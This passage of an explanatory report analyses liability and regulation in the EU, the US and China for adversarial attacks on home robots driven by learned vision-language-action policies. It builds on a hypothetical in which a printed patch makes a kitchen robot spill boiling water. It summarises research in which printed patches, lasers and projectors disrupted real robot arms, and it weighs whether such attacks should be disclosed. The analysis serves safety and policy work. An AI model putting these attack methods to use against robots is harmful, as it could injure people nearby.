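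The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex for which only a few of the act's articles apply directly. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended act, lists those articles, and Article 15 is not among them. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the move means that machinery makers should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

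The duty to deal with misleading inputs should return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. The new requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, no EU rule for high-risk machinery expressly mentions inputs designed to mislead a neural network.

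### What machinery law requires in March 2027

If the kitchen robot is machinery, its maker must already meet the safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Under section 1.2.1, control systems have to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This wording isn't limited to network break-ins, so the visitor's pattern fits it.

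The maker could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this attempt, because an attacker has to know so much to calculate a pattern. The family could reply that researchers had already printed such patterns and disrupted real robot arms with them. A visitor could also reuse a pattern that someone else had calculated. The requirement applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", which favours a stricter reading for a robot that handles boiling water than for one that folds towels.

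Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, fits the case less well. It requires the maker to protect connections to other devices, as well as safety-critical software and data, against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine also has to collect evidence of interventions in its software. These duties are relevant to stolen passwords and perhaps to a device hidden in the camera's cable. But a pattern on a cupboard leaves the software unchanged, and a court would have to stretch the word "corruption" to include an accurate camera image that the policy misinterprets.

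Some requirements apply whether or not there is an attacker. Makers must take particular care to prevent anything the machine is holding, such as a pan of boiling water, from falling or being ejected. They must also reduce risks in a fixed order, first removing the hazard through design, then adding protective measures, and finally warning users about the risks that remain. In the kitchen, the maker could first design the robot to move boiling water only in a closed container, then add an independent sensor that stops the arm when people are near. A warning to keep unfamiliar pictures off the cupboards would not make up for leaving out these measures.

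Under the regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker must get as close to it as possible. This matters for patches because a maker may be unable to buy or build a policy that resists every pattern. Existing technology is enough, however, to provide a container with a lid and a separate sensor that detects people.

### Guidance and technical standards

Machinery makers usually show that they meet such broad requirements by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

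Standards organisations are drafting EN 50742, a standard on protection against corruption, for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. They aimed to publish it in October 2026, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Many of the position papers sent to the Commission asked it to delay the two sections so that they would take effect at the same time as other cybersecurity rules. In April 2026, the Commission said it foresaw no delay.

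On 5 November 2026, the expert group endorsed guidance on the two sections, according to IBF Solutions. The guidance isn't legally binding. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers not to wait for standards, because they must assess the risks anyway and should consider the current state of science and technology to avoid liability.

The standard that best fits the kitchen robot is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers personal care robots, but excludes toys, medical devices and industrial robots. Its published scope concerns hazards from robots that people install, maintain and use properly or in ways the maker can foresee, and doesn't mention attackers.

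ISO is revising this standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed version covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different situations of use. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, criticises it for setting no limits and proposing no test methods. A maker that considered patches under such a standard would still have to decide for itself which patterns to test and how many failures to accept.

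Other standards deal with cybersecurity more directly. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, for industrial robots, includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. EN 18031, one of the standards AiMOGA cites for Mornine, covers the protection of networks, personal data and payments in radio equipment. A certificate under EN 18031 is therefore little evidence of whether a picture can make the robot drop a pan. The scope of these standards does not mention printed patterns or lasers aimed at a camera.

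### Is a printed pattern a cybersecurity matter?

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, seems broad enough to cover this attack, even though the visitor doesn't steal a password or connect to the robot. The Act applies to most products that can connect to a device or network, and defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. In EU law, a cyber threat includes any potential event or action that could disrupt an information system or harm its users or other people, and sticking up the pattern is such an action. A recital also mentions adversarial attacks among the risks that makers of high-risk AI should consider.

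Most of the act's detailed requirements concern access control, encryption, data integrity and software updates. They would have prevented much of what happened with Yarbo's shared password but would do nothing against the pattern. The act also bars makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which is more relevant to the pattern. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions.

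A patch that works only in a simulator would hardly meet this definition. The printed patches that disrupted real robot arms come closer, but researchers tested them in laboratories. The best evidence would be a test on the maker's own robot in an ordinary kitchen. A maker can't avoid the problem by not testing, because the act also requires a cybersecurity risk assessment.

After selling a robot, the maker must deal with vulnerabilities and provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. An update could include a policy retrained to resist a newly published adversarial patch. These duties and the design requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

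The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers robots already on the market. Within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability, the maker must warn the responsible national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

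In the kitchen case, the 24-hour reporting deadline would start only once the maker had reliable evidence that someone had deliberately used the pattern. The family's complaint about spilled water would not be enough by itself. Researchers who find a working pattern on their own robot don't trigger this duty, because no malicious actor has used the pattern.

The Omnibus links the Cyber Resilience Act to the AI Act. High-risk AI counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. One of those conditions is that the maker's declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The maker therefore avoids duplicate work but must still consider misleading inputs.

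The table shows which of these rules apply to the family's robot when it first reaches the EU market in March 2027.

| Rules | Start date | Apply to this robot? |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | Yes, for risks that more specific laws don't cover |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Yes, unless it is a household appliance |
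| AI Act, separately listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design and handling of flaws | 11 December 2027 | No, unless someone substantially modifies the robot later |
| High-risk AI in products, including machinery | 2 August 2028 | No |

The machinery and cybersecurity requirements for a robot depend on when that individual unit reaches the market. If a model is still on sale in 2028, new units must meet the requirements that apply by then.

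### When the robot counts as defective

The child's claim against the maker falls under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December. Robots that reached the market before that date stay under the 1985 directive.

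The child doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. The claim succeeds if the robot was defective and the defect caused the injury, unless the maker can prove one of a few exemptions. The directive expressly treats software as a product. Compensation covers medical costs and other financial losses, plus pain and suffering where national law allows it.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". It can also consider how the robot's ability to learn after sale affects its safety.

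The maker would argue that nobody can expect a product to withstand every malicious act, and that the visitor could also have tripped the robot or tipped the pan over by hand. The family would reply that people do expect that a picture on a cupboard will not make a robot throw boiling water.

The family has a better chance if its case covers the rest of the robot's design as well as the policy. A court might accept that no available policy resists all calculated patterns, but it would find it harder to excuse a robot that carries boiling water in an open pan and has no safeguard independent of the camera to stop it near a child.

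An expert should also put an ordinary picture, such as a holiday poster, in the same place and repeat the task, using cold water for safety. In some experiments, a random patch did nearly as much damage as a calculated one. If the poster would also have made the robot spill the water, the family can argue that the robot was unsafe in normal use, and the visitor's intentions matter much less.

### How the family can prove its case

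At first, the family may know only that the robot spilled boiling water. Under Article 10, a court must still presume a defect if they show that an obvious malfunction caused the injury "during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances". Carrying a pan to the sink is foreseeable use, and the word "or" makes that enough, though the maker might object that a kitchen with an attack pattern isn't an ordinary circumstance.

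The maker can try to rebut this presumption. Proving that the pattern caused the spill wouldn't be enough, because the robot's defect may be that it is so easy to mislead. The maker would have to show that the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect despite this weakness.

If the family presents a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as saved camera images, risk assessments and the results of tests with patches. The court must protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the policy consists of billions of numbers. If the maker doesn't disclose the evidence the court ordered, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

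This duty covers only evidence the maker has. If the robot saved no images, the maker has none to hand over. Machinery law requires some records, mainly of interventions in software and, for self-evolving systems, of certain safety-related decisions. Those records are meant to show authorities that the machine meets the safety requirements, so they may not contain the information needed to trace an attack through the camera.

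Under the directive, if proof remains excessively difficult for technical reasons, the family has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can also ask the court to order the family to disclose evidence. The printed pattern may be the most important piece, so the family should keep it.

### What the maker could have discovered

Under Article 11, a maker can escape liability by proving that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so it doesn't help that the maker's engineers hadn't read the research. Published warnings about patches therefore weaken this defence.

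The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a maker that knew about patches can't rely on it by showing that no good protection existed. The lack of good protection could still affect what safety people are entitled to expect, and so whether the robot was defective at all.

Under the directive, a maker that can still send software updates after the sale keeps the robot under its control, and it has to show that the defect remained undiscoverable during that period too. If someone publishes an attack on this policy in 2029, a maker still updating the robot can't rely on what researchers knew in March 2027.

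The maker can normally also defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the robot safe. Article 18 allows member states to restrict the state-of-knowledge defence under certain conditions, so the maker's liability could differ between countries.

### What the visitor's act changes

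Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the child. If the robot was defective and the child's losses come to €200,000, the child can claim the full amount from the maker, even though the visitor acted deliberately. The maker can then try to recover money from the visitor under national law. If nobody can find the visitor, or the visitor has no money, the maker bears the loss.

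If the robot was not defective, the maker owes nothing under the directive. The child then has to rely on other claims, mainly against the visitor. The decision on the defect can therefore determine whether the maker owes the full €200,000 or nothing, since the directive doesn't reduce the maker's share to reflect the visitor's guilt.

The visitor isn't liable under the directive, which covers only businesses in the product's supply chain. National law on wrongful acts still applies, and it clearly covers scalding a child on purpose. A visitor who put up the pattern as a joke, expecting the robot to freeze, could more plausibly deny intending harm but could still be liable for carelessness.

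### The owner, the policy developer and the camera supplier

Suppose the parents had ignored an update that would have protected the robot against the pattern. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone that person is responsible for, was partly to blame. A child isn't responsible for its parents, so under this rule their mistake doesn't reduce the child's claim against the maker, though national law might let the maker seek a contribution from the parents. If a parent is scalded too, a court could reduce that parent's own compensation.

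The maker can't shift its liability to the family through the terms of sale, because Article 15 of the directive makes such clauses ineffective against injured people. A business that installs a different policy without the maker's involvement and then sells the robot may count as the manufacturer of the modified robot if the modification is substantial. Roughly, a modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the original maker hadn't planned for.

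If a separate company developed the policy, it is liable alongside the maker if the policy was defective and made the robot defective. The child can claim the full amount from either of them, and they then settle their shares. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or from the maker's instructions, for example by showing that the maker asked for a policy for folding laundry and never mentioned hot liquids.

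Contracts can also affect who finally pays. If the developer was a small company when it supplied the policy, the robot maker may have agreed not to recover money from it, but this doesn't affect the child's claim. If the robot maker instead used a free open-source policy that a university had released outside any commercial activity, the robot maker is liable under the directive but the university isn't.

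The camera supplier is probably not liable, because its camera recorded the pattern accurately and no reasonable camera design would have filtered it out. The supplier could be liable if an attacker had instead inserted false images through a weakness in the camera's connection.

Many home robots come from outside the EU. If the maker is based in China, the family can claim from the company that imported the robot into the EU, so they don't have to sue in China. The family generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the claim usually expires ten years after the robot reached the market.

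### The United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Product Liability Directive, so the family's claim would mostly depend on state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product unsafe. A lidded container would be a strong example of such an alternative. The visitor's act matters more than in Europe, because many states divide damages by each party's share of the fault, and an unforeseeable criminal act can free the maker from liability.

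The Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment in the United States, adopted restrictions on foreign robots in 2026. A restriction based on origin may keep out a robot with insecure servers, but it doesn't make domestic robots' control policies resistant to attacks that use printed patterns, or give an injured child a claim for compensation.

In China, the Civil Code also makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products. The injured person can claim from either the producer or the seller, and both must act, for example by issuing a warning or a recall, if they discover a defect after sale. China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products require makers to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Unlike the 24-hour duty in Europe, this duty applies even if no attacker has used the flaw. As in Europe, it covers a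 printed pattern only if an authority regards a policy's misreading of an accurate image as a security flaw.

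## What researchers ask for before wide deployment, and whether the argument holds

European law requires companies to consider attackers, but it sets no limit on how often a robot may fail when someone puts a misleading picture in front of it. Several researchers who study these attacks want more robust policies, or at least better tests, before such robots become common, though their requests differ.

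### What the researchers ask for

In their impact statement, Chen and colleagues urge researchers "to prioritize the development of more robust DPs [diffusion policies] before their widespread application". They don't address robot makers or governments, and they don't say how robust a policy would have to be or how many robots would count as widespread use.

Wang and colleagues call for "continuously developing" defences "prior to physical-world deployments". That requirement would apply to even the first robot deployed, but continuous work can't be finished before a launch date. They warn only about "impetuous" deployment in their conclusion, so they are probably asking companies not to rush rather than proposing a ban.

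In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues ask for standard robustness tests and for a thorough evaluation of each model before deployment. A robot that did badly could still go on sale, but buyers would at least be able to find out how it did. Kalra and colleagues ask for less. They hope to raise awareness, and they suggest research on defences such as adversarial training and random changes to the input.

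The longest list comes from Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of research on VLAs. They want certificates that cover a whole task, and defences that work against printed patterns, swapped objects and manipulated lighting. They also want one system that coordinates all the safeguards on a running robot, and a shared set of tests that report task success alongside safety, because otherwise a robot that refuses almost everything would look safe. Li and colleagues warn that there is little time left to add safety to robots already in use, but they don't ask companies to stop deployment until researchers have completed the list.

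A company could run a standard test soon after someone writes one. A useful certificate for a whole task is much further off, because small errors can build up from one movement to the next. Suppose an attack can add an error of at most ε to each movement, and the robot carries over its previous error multiplied by a factor λ. After T movements, the total error is at most

e_T = ε · (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1))

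Suppose ε is 1 millimetre. If the robot corrects a tenth of its error at each step, λ is 0.9 and the total error never exceeds 1 centimetre. If it corrects nothing, λ is 1 and the error can reach 10 centimetres after 100 movements. If each error makes the next one 5% worse, λ is 1.05 and the error can reach 2.6 metres after 100 movements. A bound on single movements, like CertVLA's, is therefore not enough to keep the whole path safe. Li and colleagues expect that researchers will have to combine such bounds with a proof that the robot's path is stable, meaning roughly that λ stays below 1. For a learned policy that handles knives, cups and towels, λ will differ between situations, and nobody knows how to bound it for all of them.

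### The argument in four premises

None of these researchers spells out the full argument for putting robustness before wide deployment. It seems to need four premises:

1. People can mislead a robot's policy through its camera.
2. Someone will do this to robots in ordinary use.
3. The robot's other safeguards won't prevent serious harm.
4. Developers can make policies robust enough at an acceptable cost and within a reasonable time.

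Delaying wide deployment protects no one if nobody ever attacks the robots, or if an independent sensor always stops the arm in time. If developers can't make the policies robust enough, the delay never ends and amounts to a ban.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that people can mislead these policies. Printed patches have disrupted real robot arms in several laboratories, and Lu and colleagues got similar results by disturbing the sensors. They ran ten trials of a block-moving task for each model and attack, using a Franka arm with two cameras and a microphone. Without interference, π0 and π0-FAST succeeded in all ten trials, OpenVLA-OFT in eight and OpenVLA in five. All four models failed every trial when the team shone a laser into the camera, and none succeeded more than once when a projector added false shapes to the picture. Some attacks made the arm drop objects or collide with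 its surroundings.

The team had trained the models on only an hour of recordings from this set-up, so a commercial robot with more training might be less vulnerable. A laser that blinds the camera is also easy to detect because it turns most of the picture white, and a maker could program the robot to stop when that happens. This check would work less well against a projected shape or a printed patch, which leaves most of the picture looking normal.

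### Would anyone bother?

One objection is that attackers have easier methods than calculating an adversarial patch, which takes skill, computing time and usually some knowledge of the robot's policy. The title of one critical paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, makes this point. In the breaches of home robots, the people who found the flaws got in through shared passwords and badly protected servers. Someone who wants a robot to drop a pan can also trip it, switch off the light or put tape over the lens.

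Some of the best-known critics of research on adversarial examples helped start it. Justin Gilmer co-wrote one of the first papers on adversarial patches, and Ian Goodfellow one of the first on small perturbations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues complained that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They also questioned whether errors caused by small perturbations are a different kind of security problem from a system's other errors.

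Their complaint fits whole-image attacks on robots quite well. The experiments keep each change too small for a person to notice, but in a real home, often nobody is watching the camera feed, so an intruder would have no reason to obey that limit. The limit makes the experiments unrealistic, but it doesn't mean the robot is safer, because an intruder could make larger changes.

Printed patches and sensor attacks are closer to a specific security concern, because a visitor or passer-by can use them without breaking into anything. Li and colleagues concede that much of the research still studies digital changes while deployed robots face physical ones, and Lu and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work. The attacker in Lu and colleagues' study sends only physical signals, such as light or sound, and can switch them off, so an investigator may find nothing at the scene.

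The need for skill is also a limited obstacle, because one person can calculate a patch and thousands of others can print it. Kalra and colleagues justify giving their attacker full access on the grounds that developers increasingly deploy pre-trained models whose parameters are public, without training them further. That reasoning is fair for a small company that builds its robot on a free model, but less so for one that trains its own policy and keeps the design secret.

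Nobody can yet quantify how often attacks through the camera will happen, and the known breaches don't help because few of those robots had a learned policy that acted on camera images. The objection does show that makers should close easier ways in first, such as a password shared by all their robots. That flaw is cheap to fix and gives an intruder far more control than a patch shown to the camera would. Once makers have fixed such flaws, attacks through the camera will become more attractive by comparison.

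The robot experiments also give some support to Gilmer and colleagues' doubt about whether these errors are special, because a random patch sometimes did nearly as much damage as a calculated one. But if random patches can do such damage, companies have a reason to improve robustness before deployment even if nobody ever attacks.

### Would other safeguards contain the harm?

Wang and colleagues point out that existing robot safety methods, such as limiting speed and force or predicting where a person will move, mainly deal with hazards that arise naturally. They argue that attackers add further risk.

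Unlike an ordinary fault such as a worn joint, an attacker can choose the worst moment to cause a failure, such as when the robot is holding a knife rather than a sponge. Safety engineers often estimate how likely two parts are to fail at the same time, but that estimate is useless if someone causes both failures deliberately.

This matters less for a safeguard that doesn't use the attacked camera, such as a separate laser scanner. But if the robot also uses that camera to predict where a person will walk, one patch might disturb both the policy and the prediction.

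Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 homes have a robot and one robot in 10,000 encounters a working adversarial patch each year. If half of these ten attacks injure someone, five people are hurt each year. If an independent stop reduces the share to one attack in twenty, there is on average one injury every two years. Making the attacks ten times rarer would have the same effect, but makers have much more control over the stop than over attackers. The example assumes that attacks happen independently, which wouldn't hold for a pattern printed on the packaging of a popular product.

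Whether the safeguards are enough therefore depends on the robot. Li and colleagues write that VLAs controlling factory arms must be constrained by certified safety systems and emergency stops. These already exist for industrial arms, and workers usually know how to use them. A home may have no safety zone, and the only person nearby may be a child, so the policy itself has to be more reliable.

### Can developers make policies robust enough?

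Researchers reported in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could fool an image-recognition network, and they have been proposing and breaking defences ever since, without finding a complete one. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a paper on bypassing ten methods of detecting such pictures. Robot policies use similar image encoders, and they have to get a long series of movements right instead of one label. If "robust" means resistant to every possible pattern, a company that waits for robustness may never deploy its robots.

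Partial robustness seems to reduce normal performance much less. Lu and colleagues report that their training on simulated sensor disturbances lowered performance on undisturbed images by about 3% on average. In their table, the average loss is only about 1.4 percentage points, though π0 lost 7.8 points on long tasks. The training raised OpenVLA's success rate under moderate blurring from zero to 67% on tasks that test the handling of different objects. But under moderate electromagnetic interference, which cuts the image and joins the pieces wrongly, OpenVLA still failed every long task.

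A maker should clearly do this kind of training, because it costs little, but it doesn't justify calling the robot robust in general.

"Robust enough" therefore needs a testable definition. A regulator or a large customer might require, for instance, that an independent team with full access to the policy spend a month looking for printed patches up to a given size, and that none of the patches they find make the arm enter the space around a person. A robot might pass this test by freezing whenever it sees a patch, which would be acceptable if it folds towels but not if it is holding up a patient. The requirement has to fit the job, which is one reason a single threshold for all robots wouldn't work.

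### What waiting would cost

Someone who can't get out of bed alone may be comparing an imperfect robot with hours of waiting for a carer, or with moving out of their home. If a robot could help them today, a year's delay would deny them a year of that help, while the attack the delay guards against might never happen. Li and colleagues list fair access to assistive robots among the ethical questions researchers should address directly.

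This is a serious objection, but at present it applies to few robots, because home robots are only beginning to reach customers. Delaying a dancing robot in a theme park doesn't deprive anyone of care. It may still delay useful care robots, though, because the policies that control robots learn from recorded work, and companies will collect less data if they can't put robots into simple jobs now.

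Li and colleagues also note that vulnerable users can't always intervene when a robot follows an unsafe plan. For these users, a robot with a weak policy and no independent safeguards could be worse than no robot. A more limited robot, such as one that fetches objects and calls for help but never lifts anyone, might provide much of the benefit with far less risk.

The argument for waiting to deploy is strong when a robot carries blades or boiling liquids near people who can't move away, and depends on one camera both to do its job and to avoid hurting anyone. It is weak for an arm that sorts screws behind a barrier, because an adversarial patch there would mainly cost the owner money. The argument doesn't justify keeping all learned policies in the laboratory until they resist attacks, because nobody knows whether or when they will.

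### Alternatives to waiting

A company can start by deploying robots where a mistake does little harm or where trained people are watching. Li and colleagues compare several settings by how serious a failure could be, how closely people usually supervise the robot and how developed the rules are.

| Setting | Possible harm | Supervision | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Critical | Medium to high | Mature |
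| Healthcare and assistance | Critical | High | Strict |
| Homes | Moderate to high | Low | Emerging |
| Shops, pavements and other public spaces | Moderate | Low | Emerging |
| Farms and other outdoor work | Moderate | Very low | Developing |

On these ratings, factories are a better place to start than homes, even though a factory robot can do more damage. The ratings are broad judgements, and some robots don't fit them. A "moderate" rating seems too low for a 90-kilogram garden robot that can pin a person to the ground, and an assistive robot that is supervised in a hospital may not be supervised in someone's flat. In public spaces, strangers can also rearrange what the robot sees, which is mostly not a problem in factories.

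**Staged release.** A maker can deliver a small number of robots first and expand only if they prove safe. This works well for finding common faults but poorly for rare ones. Suppose 100 robots each work 2,000 hours in a year without a serious accident. The true rate could still be as high as about one accident per 67,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 robots working the same hours would have about 300 serious accidents a year. Attacks are even harder to discover this way, because an attacker has little reason to target only 100 robots. The maker therefore also has to pay people to attack the robots during the early stages.

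**Outside testing.** Independent testers have less reason than the maker to stop looking for weaknesses once the results are good. They need to test the actual robot. Lu and colleagues report strong agreement between their simulator and their real arm, but their π0 results don't support this. Under the strongest simulated light projection, π0 still completed between 77% and 98% of its tasks, depending on the task group. With a real projector, it succeeded once in ten trials. The tasks and training differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a maker that relied on the simulator would have badly overestimated how well π0 withstands the attack. Li and colleagues also recommend combining large simulated tests with selected physical ones.

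One test before sale isn't enough, because makers keep updating their robots. An update that teaches a robot to load a dishwasher could also make it easier to mislead. Li and colleagues call the gradual loss of earlier safe behaviour "safety drift" and want sets of tests that developers can rerun after every update.

**Incident reporting.** After an attack with a printed patch, the owner may know only that the robot dropped something, which wouldn't start Europe's 24-hour reporting deadline. A useful reporting system would also collect unexplained movements and the camera images from just before them. Although one dropped cup proves nothing, 50 dropped in front of the same cereal box would be a strong clue that the box is involved. Li and colleagues suggest combining data from a whole fleet to find failures that the robots share. Owners would have to agree to this, and they have good reason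 to hesitate because the images show the inside of their homes and there have already been breaches.

When DJI, Yarbo and Unitree responded to reports of security flaws, they discussed matters such as server access, passwords and a radio link. Those answers are useful, but a buyer can't learn from them whether a picture on the table can mislead a robot's policy. A buyer would also learn almost nothing about this from a claim that the robot was "tested for cybersecurity". A maker could answer the question by publishing which adversarial patches and sensor disturbances it tested, how much the testers knew about the policy, how many trials they ran on the real robot and whether the emergency stop works without the camera.

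### Should researchers publish their attacks?

Researchers in this field publish their work in detail. Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues link to their code on the first page of their papers. Kalra and colleagues released all their code and the trained policies so that others could repeat the experiments. Chen and colleagues printed their algorithms step by step, with the settings. In their impact statement, they warn readers about the attacks but don't discuss whether publishing the algorithms could help an attacker.

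There are good reasons to release attack code. Developers need a way to produce attacks so they can train a policy on attacked images and check whether the training worked. Other researchers need the code to find mistakes, and several papers in this field report averages that don't match their own tables. Secrecy would also achieve little, since the basic search method has been public for years and anyone who can train a neural network can adapt it. Lu and colleagues also used existing methods, selecting eight ways to disturb a sensor from earlier security research and trying them on robots.

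However, published code saves attackers weeks of work and enables attacks by people who could never have written it. In ordinary computer security, researchers usually tell the company first and give it time to fix the flaw. This is harder with an adversarial patch. If the flaw is in a free model, the researchers may not know which companies use it. Even if they do, those companies may have no complete fix, so a delay of three months might change nothing. Publishing the code then leaves robots already in people's homes open to attack.

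Who a release helps depends on what the researchers include in it. An explanation of the method mainly helps other specialists. Working code helps anyone with some programming experience and a graphics card. A finished pattern that works on a particular commercial robot helps anyone with a printer, and other researchers don't need it because they can calculate their own. Wang and colleagues reproduced some of their finished patches in the paper, but the target was a research model that few people would have had at home.

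A sensible rule would be to publish methods and code for attacks on research models, as these groups did, but to treat a pattern that works against a robot on sale like any other dangerous security flaw. The researchers would send the pattern to the maker, give it time to retrain the policy, restrict what the robot may carry or warn its customers, and then publish the result without the printable file. If the maker dismissed them, as Yarbo at first dismissed Makris, they could still warn owners that a picture can make the robot move dangerously, and let an independent laboratory confirm it.
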